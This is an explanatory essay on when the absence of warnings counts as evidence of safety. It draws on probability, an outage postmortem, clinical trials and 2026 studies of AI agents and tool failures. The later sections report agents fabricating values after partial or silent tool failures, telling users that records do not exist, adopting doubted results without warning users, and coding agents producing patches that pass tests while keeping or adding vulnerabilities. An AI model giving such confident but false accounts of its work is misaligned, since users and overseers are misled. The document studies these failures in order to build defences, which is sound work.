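# Treating the Absence of Warnings as Evidence of Safety in AI Training and Oversight

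## When the absence of a warning is evidence, and when it is not

People who build and oversee AI systems rely on warnings such as failed tests, error messages, flags from monitoring programs and reports of problems in use. When no warning comes, they usually conclude that all is well and train the system further, release it or leave it running. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, often draw the same conclusion about their own work. Whether the conclusion is sound depends on how likely a fault would have been to produce a warning, and basic probability theory shows how much.

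In this section, a silence is the absence of any warning from a channel that could have given one. A silence can mislead. For example, the developers of a small project in a public GitHub repository have stopped changing its code, but the libraries it relies on keep changing, so they schedule a job to run the project's tests every night and email them if a test fails. They get no email for ninety nights, but on the last thirty the job never ran, because GitHub switches off scheduled jobs in a public repository after 60 days without activity there, according to its *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub may also drop a scheduled job when load is high, as it is at the start of every hour. In either case, the developers get no email, just as they would if the tests had passed.

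Companies that run many such jobs plan for this. *Periodic Job Monitoring*, a guide for engineers at GitLab, another code-hosting company, points out that ordinary alerts about slow or late jobs work only if the job starts. GitLab therefore has important jobs contact an outside service each time they run, and the service raises an alarm if a job doesn't make contact on time. Google's engineers built their scheduler to skip a job rather than risk launching it twice, because a second launch can be impossible to undo (a newsletter sent twice can't be recalled). This means some jobs will not run, so Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* advises job owners to monitor the effects of each job independently.

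### How much a silence is worth

A check's recall and false alarm rate determine whether the absence of a warning is evidence of safety. Recall is the share of real faults that the check catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the check wrongly flags. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false alarm rate "specificity", so results from medical testing apply directly.

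A check stays silent on a faulty case with probability 1 − recall, and on a sound case with probability 1 − false alarm rate. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio of silence:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as how many times more, or less, likely patients with the disease are to get that result than patients without it. The formula appears as the "negative likelihood ratio" in *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, a review of coronavirus testing.

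To use the ratio, one needs a starting estimate of how likely a fault is. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a fault after a silence, and the chance of no fault after a silence:

P(fault | silence) = P(silence | fault) × P(fault) / P(silence)

P(no fault | silence) = P(silence | no fault) × P(no fault) / P(silence)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(silence) and leaves a statement about odds, that is, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault:

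posterior odds of a fault = prior odds × (1 − recall) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Prior odds are the odds before anyone takes the silence into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a fault, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the check has a 5% false alarm rate. Among a thousand such systems, we would expect 100 to be faulty and 900 to be sound. The check would wrongly flag 45 of the sound systems and give no warning for the other 855. The number of faulty systems that also get no warning depends only on the check's recall.

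| Recall | Faulty systems that pass in silence (of 100) | Sound systems that pass in silence (of 900) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 1.00 | 10% |

If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound systems, the value of seeing no warning depends on how many faults it catches. If it catches 95% of them, no warning is strong evidence that a system is sound. If it catches 60%, no warning cuts the chance of a fault by only a little more than half. If it catches 5%, no warning is worth nothing as evidence, because the check flags faulty and sound systems equally often. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical screening, calls a test useless when its sensitivity equals its false positive rate.

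The false alarm rate affects the value of a silence far less than recall does. With recall fixed at 60%, silence from a check that never raises a false alarm would lower the 10% chance of a fault to 4.3%, and silence from one that wrongly flags a fifth of sound systems would lower it to 5.3%. The prior also matters a good deal. If the chance of a fault had started at 50%, the same silence at 60% recall would have left it at about 30%.

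A check's recall over all faults depends on its coverage, the share of activity it examines. Suppose a check catches 95% of the faults in the cases it examines, but examines only one case in five, chosen at random. Its recall over all faults is then 19%, and its false alarm rate over all sound cases falls from 5% to 1%. Silence from this check lowers a 10% chance of a fault only to 8.3%, while a reader who knew only the 95% figure would have expected 0.6%. An overseer who knows which cases the check examined should use the 95% recall for silence about those cases, and give no weight to silence about the rest.

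### Five explanations of the same silence

A warning can be absent because there is no fault, because nothing checked for one, because a check missed it, because a warning was raised but not passed on, or because the system behaved differently while it was being watched. To the person who would receive the warning, all five cases look the same. The formula counts the last four as missed faults, but they have different causes, and a check that handles one of them very well can be useless against another.

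On the night of 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer who meant to clear a standby server instead deleted about 300 gigabytes from the company's main database. When engineers went to fetch the daily backup, they found the storage empty. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why. The backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error. The system detected the failures and sent emails about them, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication, so the warnings never reached the engineers.

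Nobody had checked the backups directly either. GitLab did not regularly test whether it could restore a backup, because nobody was responsible for doing so. It had also left snapshots of whole disks switched off on its database servers, because it assumed that its other backup procedures were enough. The absence of warnings, which carried no information, had thus helped to justify going without an additional safeguard. GitLab eventually restored the database from a copy that an engineer had made for an unrelated purpose about six hours before the deletion. It lost the data that users had entered since then, including at least 5,000 projects.

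A warning reaches someone only if the check examines the faulty case, detects the fault and delivers its message. Recall is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the step before it succeeded. A check that examines 90% of cases, detects 80% of the faults in them and delivers 90% of its messages has a recall of about 65%. At GitLab, no message could arrive, so recall and the false alarm rate were both zero. The likelihood ratio for silence was therefore 1, and months without a warning would not have changed the odds of a broken backup.

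The same night, one engineer also made the opposite error by reading silence as a sign of a fault. Before the deletion, the engineers had been trying to copy the main database to the standby server with a tool that printed nothing and appeared to hang. The tool was waiting for the main server to start sending data, and it normally prints nothing while it waits, so its silence was no evidence of a fault. The engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files behind and decided to clear the directory, but ran the deletion on the wrong machine.

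A long run without alarms can be a sign that a check has stopped working. A working nightly check with a 5% false alarm rate should raise a false alarm about once every twenty nights, even if nothing is ever wrong. If its results are independent from night to night, it has less than a 5% chance of raising no alarms for sixty nights in a row, whereas a check that has stopped running is certain to raise none. Sixty nights without an alarm are therefore a reason to test whether the check still works.

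Changed behaviour is the hardest of the five to deal with, because a measurement of recall may not reveal it. During the Second World War, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast was ominous, since it suggested that a secret organisation was holding back for one coordinated blow. *Seq rerun absence of evidence is evidence of absence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, rebuts the argument by separating three hypotheses: saboteurs who act when they can, saboteurs who lie low, and no saboteurs. The lack of sabotage is evidence against the first, but it does not change the odds between the other two, because both would produce about the same amount of visible trouble, so those odds depend only on the prior.

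In the running example, suppose the 10% chance of a fault consists of an 8% chance of an ordinary fault, which the check catches 95% of the time, and a 2% chance of a hidden fault, which doesn't show while the check is running and so gets flagged no more often than a sound system does. If the check raises no warning, the chance of an ordinary fault drops from 8% to about 0.5%. The chance of a hidden fault rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because ruling out most ordinary faults makes both remaining possibilities, a hidden fault and a sound system, more likely. The total chance of a fault is then 2.6%, and hidden faults account for over four fifths of it. This total is more than four times the 0.6% that one would compute from the check's record on ordinary faults.

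Warren's stronger claim, that quiet is positive evidence of a plot, also requires recall to be lower than the false alarm rate. Silence raises the odds of a fault only when a faulty system is less likely to produce a warning than a sound one. A disciplined organisation might meet this condition if it restrained angry individuals around it, some of whom would otherwise have acted on their own. But anyone who holds this view must accept that scattered acts of sabotage would have been evidence against a plot.

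### Whether absent evidence is evidence

That last requirement is a general law, and it is central to an apparent conflict between two well-known sayings. Medical statisticians teach that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, while writers on probability reply that it is always evidence of absence.

The case for the medical saying comes from clinical trials. A trial compares two treatments, and by convention researchers announce a difference only if the result is "statistically significant", usually at the 5% level. In the terms used above, a real difference between the treatments corresponds to the fault, and a significant result corresponds to the warning. The trial's recall is its statistical power, the chance of a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists, and its false alarm rate is the 5% level. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence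 of absence*, object to calling a trial without a significant result "negative", as if it had shown that the treatments work equally well. Most such trials were too small to show this. Of 71 trials without a significant result that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1978 and 1979, only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

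Their clearest example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. If the treatments differed by the amount that mattered to doctors, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. At a 5% significance level, this trial matches the bottom row of the table. Recall equals the false alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio of silence, here a nonsignificant result, is 1, and the result should not have changed anyone's belief about whether the treatments differed by that amount.

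The same article describes 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in patients who had suffered a heart attack. Only five found a significant benefit, but other researchers later pooled the trials and found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Since the effect was real, five successes out of 24 give a rough estimate of recall, about 21%. One trial without a significant result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83, so it should have lowered a doctor's confidence that the drug worked from 50% to about 45%. Instead, as Altman and Bland recount, the lack of significant results in most of the trials led to a long delay before the value of streptokinase became clear.

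The reply from probability theory starts from an identity. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, writes the probability of a hypothesis H as an average over the two possible outcomes of an observation, E and not-E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The present probability of H is the average of its probabilities after seeing E and after not seeing E, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if seeing E would raise the probability of H, not seeing E must lower it. In the running example with 60% recall, the check raises a warning in 105 of the thousand cases, and 60 of those are real faults, so a warning raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 57%. In the other 895 cases, the absence of a warning lowers it to 4.5%. Weighted by how often each happens, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, so nobody can design a check whose results will be reassuring on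 average.

Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Courts treated a wicked life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches supposedly like to appear virtuous. The rule also applies to the oversight of machines. If a team dismisses every flag from its monitoring software as a false alarm, it has decided that a flag does not raise the chance of a fault. It must then also hold that a week without flags does not lower that chance.

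The two sayings are compatible, because the second applies only when the observation is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Where recall exceeds the false alarm rate, silence is always some evidence of soundness. In the octreotide trial the two rates were equal, so silence was not evidence. In most of the trials that worry Altman and Bland, recall is only a little higher than the false alarm rate, so silence is evidence, but too weak to support the conclusion people draw from it. Martin Burton, writing for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, notes that when large trials find no detectable difference, reviewers do conclude that a treatment for practical purposes "does not work", and see no need for further studies. Recall in such trials is high enough to justify that conclusion.

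Part of the disagreement is only about words, because *no evidence* can mean either that a search found nothing or that nobody searched. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a post on the same forum, illustrates the difference with Bigfoot. Explorers' failure to find the creature gives us a reason to doubt it exists only if they went looking for it. When someone claims that there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland similarly advise asking first whether there are any data at all, and then how large an effect the data can rule out.

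A more serious objection comes from geology and palaeontology. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* disputes the view that absence counts as evidence only when finding evidence was highly likely. Researchers in these fields can seldom assume that it was, since most traces of the past have perished, yet they routinely argue from missing traces. Brewer argues that such arguments are valuable because they prompt researchers to investigate the auxiliary hypotheses on which the main one depends. This counts against a rule with a threshold, but much less against the formula, which has no threshold and treats the absence of a trace as weak evidence when the trace was unlikely to be found. If a trace had only a 1% chance of surviving and coming to light, and could not exist at all were the hypothesis false, its absence lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50%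 to 49.7%. Brewer's proposal is still useful when evidence is missing, because the auxiliary question most worth investigating is often one about recall, namely whether a trace would have survived.

Often nobody knows the recall. It is then tempting to leave it out of the reckoning, but the formula still needs a number, and an honest one reflects the doubt. Suppose that an overseer thinks it equally likely that a check works well, with 95% recall, and that it is useless, with 5%. The average is 50%, and one silence lowers the running example's 10% chance to 5.5%. A second silence from the same check on the same system lowers it only to 5.3%, even if the two runs are otherwise independent, because the faulty systems that survive the first silence are mostly those in the world where the check is useless. Repetition adds little until somebody finds out which kind of check it is. (How far a long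 run of trials can bound a failure rate, when each trial would reveal a failure, is a separate calculation.)

The inference "no warning, so no fault" therefore treats silence as stronger evidence than the channel's recall justifies. An overseer who assumes 95% recall when the true figure is 60% will estimate the chance of a fault at 0.6% when it is 4.5%. If the true recall is 5%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 17. Ignoring silence altogether is also a mistake, because the estimated chance of a fault would stay at 10% even after the system passed a check with 95% recall, and most of what good testing can provide would be lost. Whether the remaining chance is small enough to act on depends on how much harm a missed fault would do compared with a false alarm.

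## Agents that read a missing error message as success

An AI agent gets its information through tools, such as file systems, databases and web services. The agent's language model calls a tool by writing its name and the inputs to send. The harness, ordinary software around the model, runs the call and adds the response to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer based on that response. The model can react to an error message, but it gets no such warning when a tool misinterprets the request and returns a well-formed but wrong result.

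In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial people-search API (a service that other programs can query) for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they typed the range as "51,200", the format the service expects, they got 28,417 results. With "51-200" they got 160,884, exactly as many as with no size limit, so the service had dropped the condition. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of the service's term "vp", they got zero results. Every response carried the status code 200, which means success.

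An error message is a warning channel, and its recall is zero for faults like these, which never trigger it. Sound requests don't trigger it either, so the likelihood ratio of a missing error is 1, and its absence gives the agent no evidence that the call worked. The agent can catch the fault only by noticing something odd in the content. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often this happens by running six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injecting single faults. The agents treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

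If we treat the last two figures, 58.8% and 26.8%, as recall and false alarm rate, an agent is (1 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.268), or about 0.56, times as likely to raise no objection to a wrong result as to a correct one. If a tenth of a tool's results are wrong, a result that the agent accepts without comment still has a 5.9% chance of being wrong. Kraishan also tested an instruction to check every result on two models from one family. The models objected to 60.6% of the wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

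Models can also miss a fault when the tool response plainly contains no answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tool responses without a usable value. The model made up a value or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases when the status field read "ok" and the word "REDACTED" appeared in place of the value, but never when the status field read "error".

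### How faulty data becomes a confident answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, followed such faults through to the final answer. They built a test environment with a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks, each needing a minimum of between two and seven tool calls. In each faulted run, they set one tool call to fail in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, cleared on half of all retries, while others, such as a denied permission, never cleared. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents attempted every workable combination of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

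A separate model compared each final answer with the known truth and graded it as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable, or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value). In one fabrication, a truncated read returned only half of the rows. The agent added these up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750.

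Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 25.9% of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7% and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5%. An agent's success rate was a poor guide to how it failed. Claude Haiku got the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault mattered more:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
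|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, such as half the rows | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Output arrives garbled | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| No permission to open the file | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Call times out | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ends with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or resource not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
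| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

For every agent, partial data led to more fabrication than any other fault. The 38.3% fabrication rate is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for instance because there was only one row to return. Still, fault type accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for 3.8%, so most of the variation had other causes.

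Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them. On faults that never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while those that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. This counts against the rival explanation that agents retry a broken call repeatedly and then invent something under pressure. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so runs with that fault fall into the low-retry group almost automatically.

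A second experiment, by Kaynar and colleagues, gives better evidence because it broke the same call at the same point and varied only the response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, in 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% after a plain statement that the data were unavailable. The content of the response therefore affects how often agents fabricate, although it made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%). When data came back partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Repeating the identical call would not have exposed the fault, however, because the tool degraded the data each time.

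Written reasoning offers some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7%. The instruction did not lower it when the data was partial (38% before, 40% after), since an agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to report one.

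The most effective remedy combined a second, stronger model, which monitored the agent's steps once an error had appeared, with a series of checks on the final answer. Code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main values and recomputed sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. If an answer contained no checkable value, the agent had to restate it. A language model checked whether the answer addressed the question only after these steps. The agent could revise a rejected answer once.

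The full arrangement cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code checks alone cut fabrication to 13.4%. In an early version, a language model judged whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

These checks did little against partial data. Fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1% with the full arrangement, and was 40.7% with only the code checks. The overseeing model started only after an error message, the same signal whose absence had misled the agent, so it never acted in 224 of 324 partial-data runs. The code checks could not help much either, because a sum computed from half the rows is consistent with those rows.

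Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault for every one of these runs, so the rates do not show how often agents fabricate in ordinary use. Two of the four agents run on Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and none runs on one of today's strongest models, but more capable models have the same weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and still did so 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

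### How often real services fail silently

Real services also fail without reporting an error, even when no one has injected a fault. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a database of molecules with drug-like properties, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The other nine returned counts between 2 and 83 times the correct number.

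Three of the APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six returned fewer records than requested without an error, out of the 14 that Dip and colleagues could test for this. Eleven of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one of these ways. Because Dip and colleagues chose which mistakes to test, the figure shows how common silent failure is among APIs, not how often an agent will trigger it.

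Whether a bad request fails silently depends largely on how the service publishes its rules. Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 bad requests produced an error when the service's machine-readable description stated the permitted values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a sentence for human readers stated them. Software in front of the service produced 110 of the 111 errors, and that software can enforce only machine-readable rules.

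In one service, the description of the "department" field gave one example, although the service accepted at least eighteen names. Twelve models made 88 attempts and chose a name that the service did not recognise every time. After Li and colleagues added the full list to the machine-readable description, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. Without the list, the agents rarely recovered. In 94 runs that ended with zero results, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs, they told the user that no such records existed. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors.

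Information can also disappear between the service and the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 biology tools. They traced 52 to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects an API to an agent. The agent they tested generally told the user when a service refused access, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

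### A check that works without the right answer

A harness usually cannot look up the right answer, but it can test whether a service's answers fit together. Dip and colleagues use properties that every correct API must satisfy, known as invariants. Their main one applies to counts. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. Every such record either meets a second condition B or does not, so

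N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

When an agent requests the first of these counts, the harness requests the other two itself and checks the sum. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 samples that passed quality control (A). Of these, 30 are labelled "tumor" (B) and 90 are not. Ten of those 90 are labelled "tumor-adjacent". The agent has to count the tumours among the 120 samples.

| Behaviour of the API | A and B | A and not B | A | Does the sum fit? |
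|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 90 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the tumour filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No |
| Reports at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | No |
| Matches any label that begins with "tumor" | 40 | 80 | 120 | Yes |

The check exposes an ignored filter because both queries return 120 results, and the counts add up to 240 instead of 120. It misses the loose match on labels because the API makes the same mistake in both queries and the errors cancel. To find an ignored filter wherever it occurs, the harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition.

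Lists and requests have invariants too. Every record in a filtered list must match the filter, no record may appear twice, and a request may use only documented parameters. The harness can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes. This test caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the public APIs had ignored.

How reliable a pass is depends on which faults are present. After finalizing their method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 counting tasks, without a language model. The faulty APIs gave 132 wrong counts, and the check caught 79 of them, a recall of 60%. It also withheld 43 of the 84 correct counts, because the fault had corrupted the extra queries instead of the answer. Of the 94 counts that passed, 53 (56%) were wrong, only slightly below the 61% that were wrong before any check. A pass is more reliable in ordinary use, because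 most APIs are presumably sound most of the time and a sound one nearly always passes.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

An agent that detects a fault may not act on it. Dip and colleagues tested this with seven open models on 36 counting tasks and six types of fault. They separated three factors: evidence that the result is wrong, permission to answer that the count cannot be determined, and enforcement, in which the harness rather than the model controls what happens to a suspect result.

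| What the harness or the prompt adds | Wrong answers under silent faults |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Permission to abstain, without a check | 73.3% |
| A warning when the count check fails | 70.1% |
| The warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% |
| The harness withholds the failed count | 1.7% |

Evidence has to come from outside the response. When a second model judged the response alone, 70.8% of answers stayed wrong even though the harness blocked every result the judge rejected. When the judge was also given the counts from the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

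When the better-informed judge's verdict was only advice, 71.2% were still wrong. The judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but in 77.4% of those the agent reported the flagged count anyway. The agent therefore heeded a flag in at most 19% of faulted runs. Unlike GitLab's backup warnings, which never reached anyone, these warnings reached the agent but changed little.

The agents often noticed the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrupted the output of a code-execution tool. Two Qwen reasoning models questioned the output in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they later adopted it, and mentioned the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all the models that adopted false search results or code outputs, only 4.2% of final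 answers included a warning to the user. Silent ingestion therefore explains only part of the problem, since these agents still gave the number after seeing a reason to doubt it.

Permission to abstain made such a difference because agents otherwise default to giving a number, a habit that training may reinforce by rewarding guesses. Permission had no effect without evidence, since the agents then had no reason to abstain. Sethi and colleagues found that a similar prompt works on its own when the evidence is already in the response. When they required the model to write a status line reading "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, fabricated values and false excuses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% of responses.

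Enforcement made the share of wrong answers vary much less between models. With a warning and permission, it ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven models. When the harness withheld the count, no model exceeded 4%. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of runs without a check, and in at most 1.4% when the harness withheld the count. A warning alone lowered the rate to 11.3% for one of the three, but the other two stayed above 50%.

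The improvement comes almost entirely from abstaining. When the harness withheld the count, the seven open models said in 95.8% of faulted runs that it could not be determined, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Their accuracy on tasks without a fault stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks involved a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of all tasks, and about a quarter of its answers would be wrong. With the withholding harness, it would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong.

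Dip and colleagues also tried to have the harness recover the right count automatically by computing it another way. On the faults the method was designed for, it produced 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. On the six new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and labelled 49 of those wrong counts as verified, which is worse for the user than leaving them unchecked.

Agents can recover when the harness turns a silent fault into an error and there is another way to get the answer. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. When the harness sent the requests unchecked, 89.8% of answers were wrong. When it rejected the unknown parameter before sending the request and returned an error, the agents could look for the right one. Wrong answers fell to 21.3%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

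Warnings can also help if they point to an alternative. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) attached warnings to suspicious tool results and named other tools that could do the job. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the gain disappeared when the warnings left out the list of tools. The method also needs a visible irregularity, such as a negative price. When Dip and colleagues applied it to their counting tasks, it issued a warning in only 3.5% of faulted runs.

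Dip and colleagues got their main results from services they built themselves, with invented records and faults that never clear. They confirmed ignored filters and short pages in real APIs, but did not confirm most of the other faults. The seven open models are weaker than the current leading models. The GPT-5.6 models all come from one company, and the logs of their counting runs are not public.

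### What tests missed in one running system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines how long silent failures last in practice and who eventually finds them, which experiments with injected faults cannot show. Wu studied a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents, each with a period when something was failing while every automatic indicator showed green. These periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the failures, while 4,286 unit tests (automated tests of individual pieces of code) kept passing through most of the incidents.

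The tests did poorly partly because of how Wu chose the incidents. A failure that a test caught at once never became a silent incident, so the collection can't be used to measure what share of failures the tests catch. It does show that serious failures occurred even though thousands of tests passed. Wu also examined 15 of the incidents and found that the system's separate rule-based checks could not have fully prevented any of them, although checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from happening again.

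In one incident, the agent reported an error as news. A malformed character cut a request short, and the service returned an error. A logging function wrote that error into the same output stream as the data, so a store of research notes filled with error messages. A language model assigned to find themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu's most important repair was to send log messages to a separate stream so that they could no longer be mistaken for data.

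Two other incidents involved checks that no longer worked. In the first, the program looked for the instructions of 67 rule-based checks in the wrong field, so for months they ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. In the other, the 60-day incident, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It also blocked the tools that Wu used to diagnose the problem, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu changed the tools to record denied access separately from an empty result.

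Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would and has a language model review the previous day's output. The reviewing model has found real faults, but it has also had bugs and once reported a truncation that had not happened.

These findings come from one system with an unusually attentive owner, so the 70% figure may not hold elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with help from the AI model Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent reader checked the classification. The study also omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so some failures may have stayed silent for longer than 60 days.

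## Passing tests and reports of completion

A software test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with what the test's author expected. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it passes when every comparison succeeds. A pass means that the failures the authors tested for did not occur on the inputs they chose. It is no evidence about faults that no test would expose, so the tests of Wu's assistant could keep passing while parts of it were failing. A pass is therefore an absence of warnings, and its value depends on the suite's recall for each kind of fault. A suite can have high recall for wrong calculations and almost none for security flaws.

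Many benchmarks for AI coding agents use tests as their only grader. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which shows that the patch has not broken the functions they cover. The agent sees none of these tests, which makes it harder to write code that merely satisfies them.

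### Security flaws behind passing tests

Security flaws often survive functional tests, because a program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected such cases by giving 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks (software that organises the work of one or more agents), all running on GPT-4o-mini. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in 65 it had to repair a vulnerability from a real project. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

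Bai and colleagues checked whether each patch parsed and passed the available functional checks, including any tests that came with the task. They then scanned it with Bandit, a program that searches Python code for insecure patterns, and gave it a risk score. The score rose when data from a user could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. A patch counted as a suspected silent failure if it parsed and passed the functional checks but the scan or the score flagged it.

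One author examined all 252 suspects by hand and confirmed 170. Of these, 131 contained a clear vulnerability and 39 had a partial defence that an attacker could plausibly get around. A second author independently judged 35 of the cases and agreed on 28.

| Type of failure | Confirmed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the agent leaves out a necessary defence | 82 (48%) | It keeps a dangerous function call from the original code |
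| Introduction: the repair adds a new vulnerability | 52 (31%) | It writes a secret key into the code as plain text |
| Inadequacy: the agent adds a defence that does not hold | 36 (21%) | It checks a file path as text, which a differently written path can evade |

One of the omissions came from a task to repair code that built a system command from outside input. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the call that ran the command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. Bai and colleagues rated 75 of the 170 flaws as critical or high in severity.

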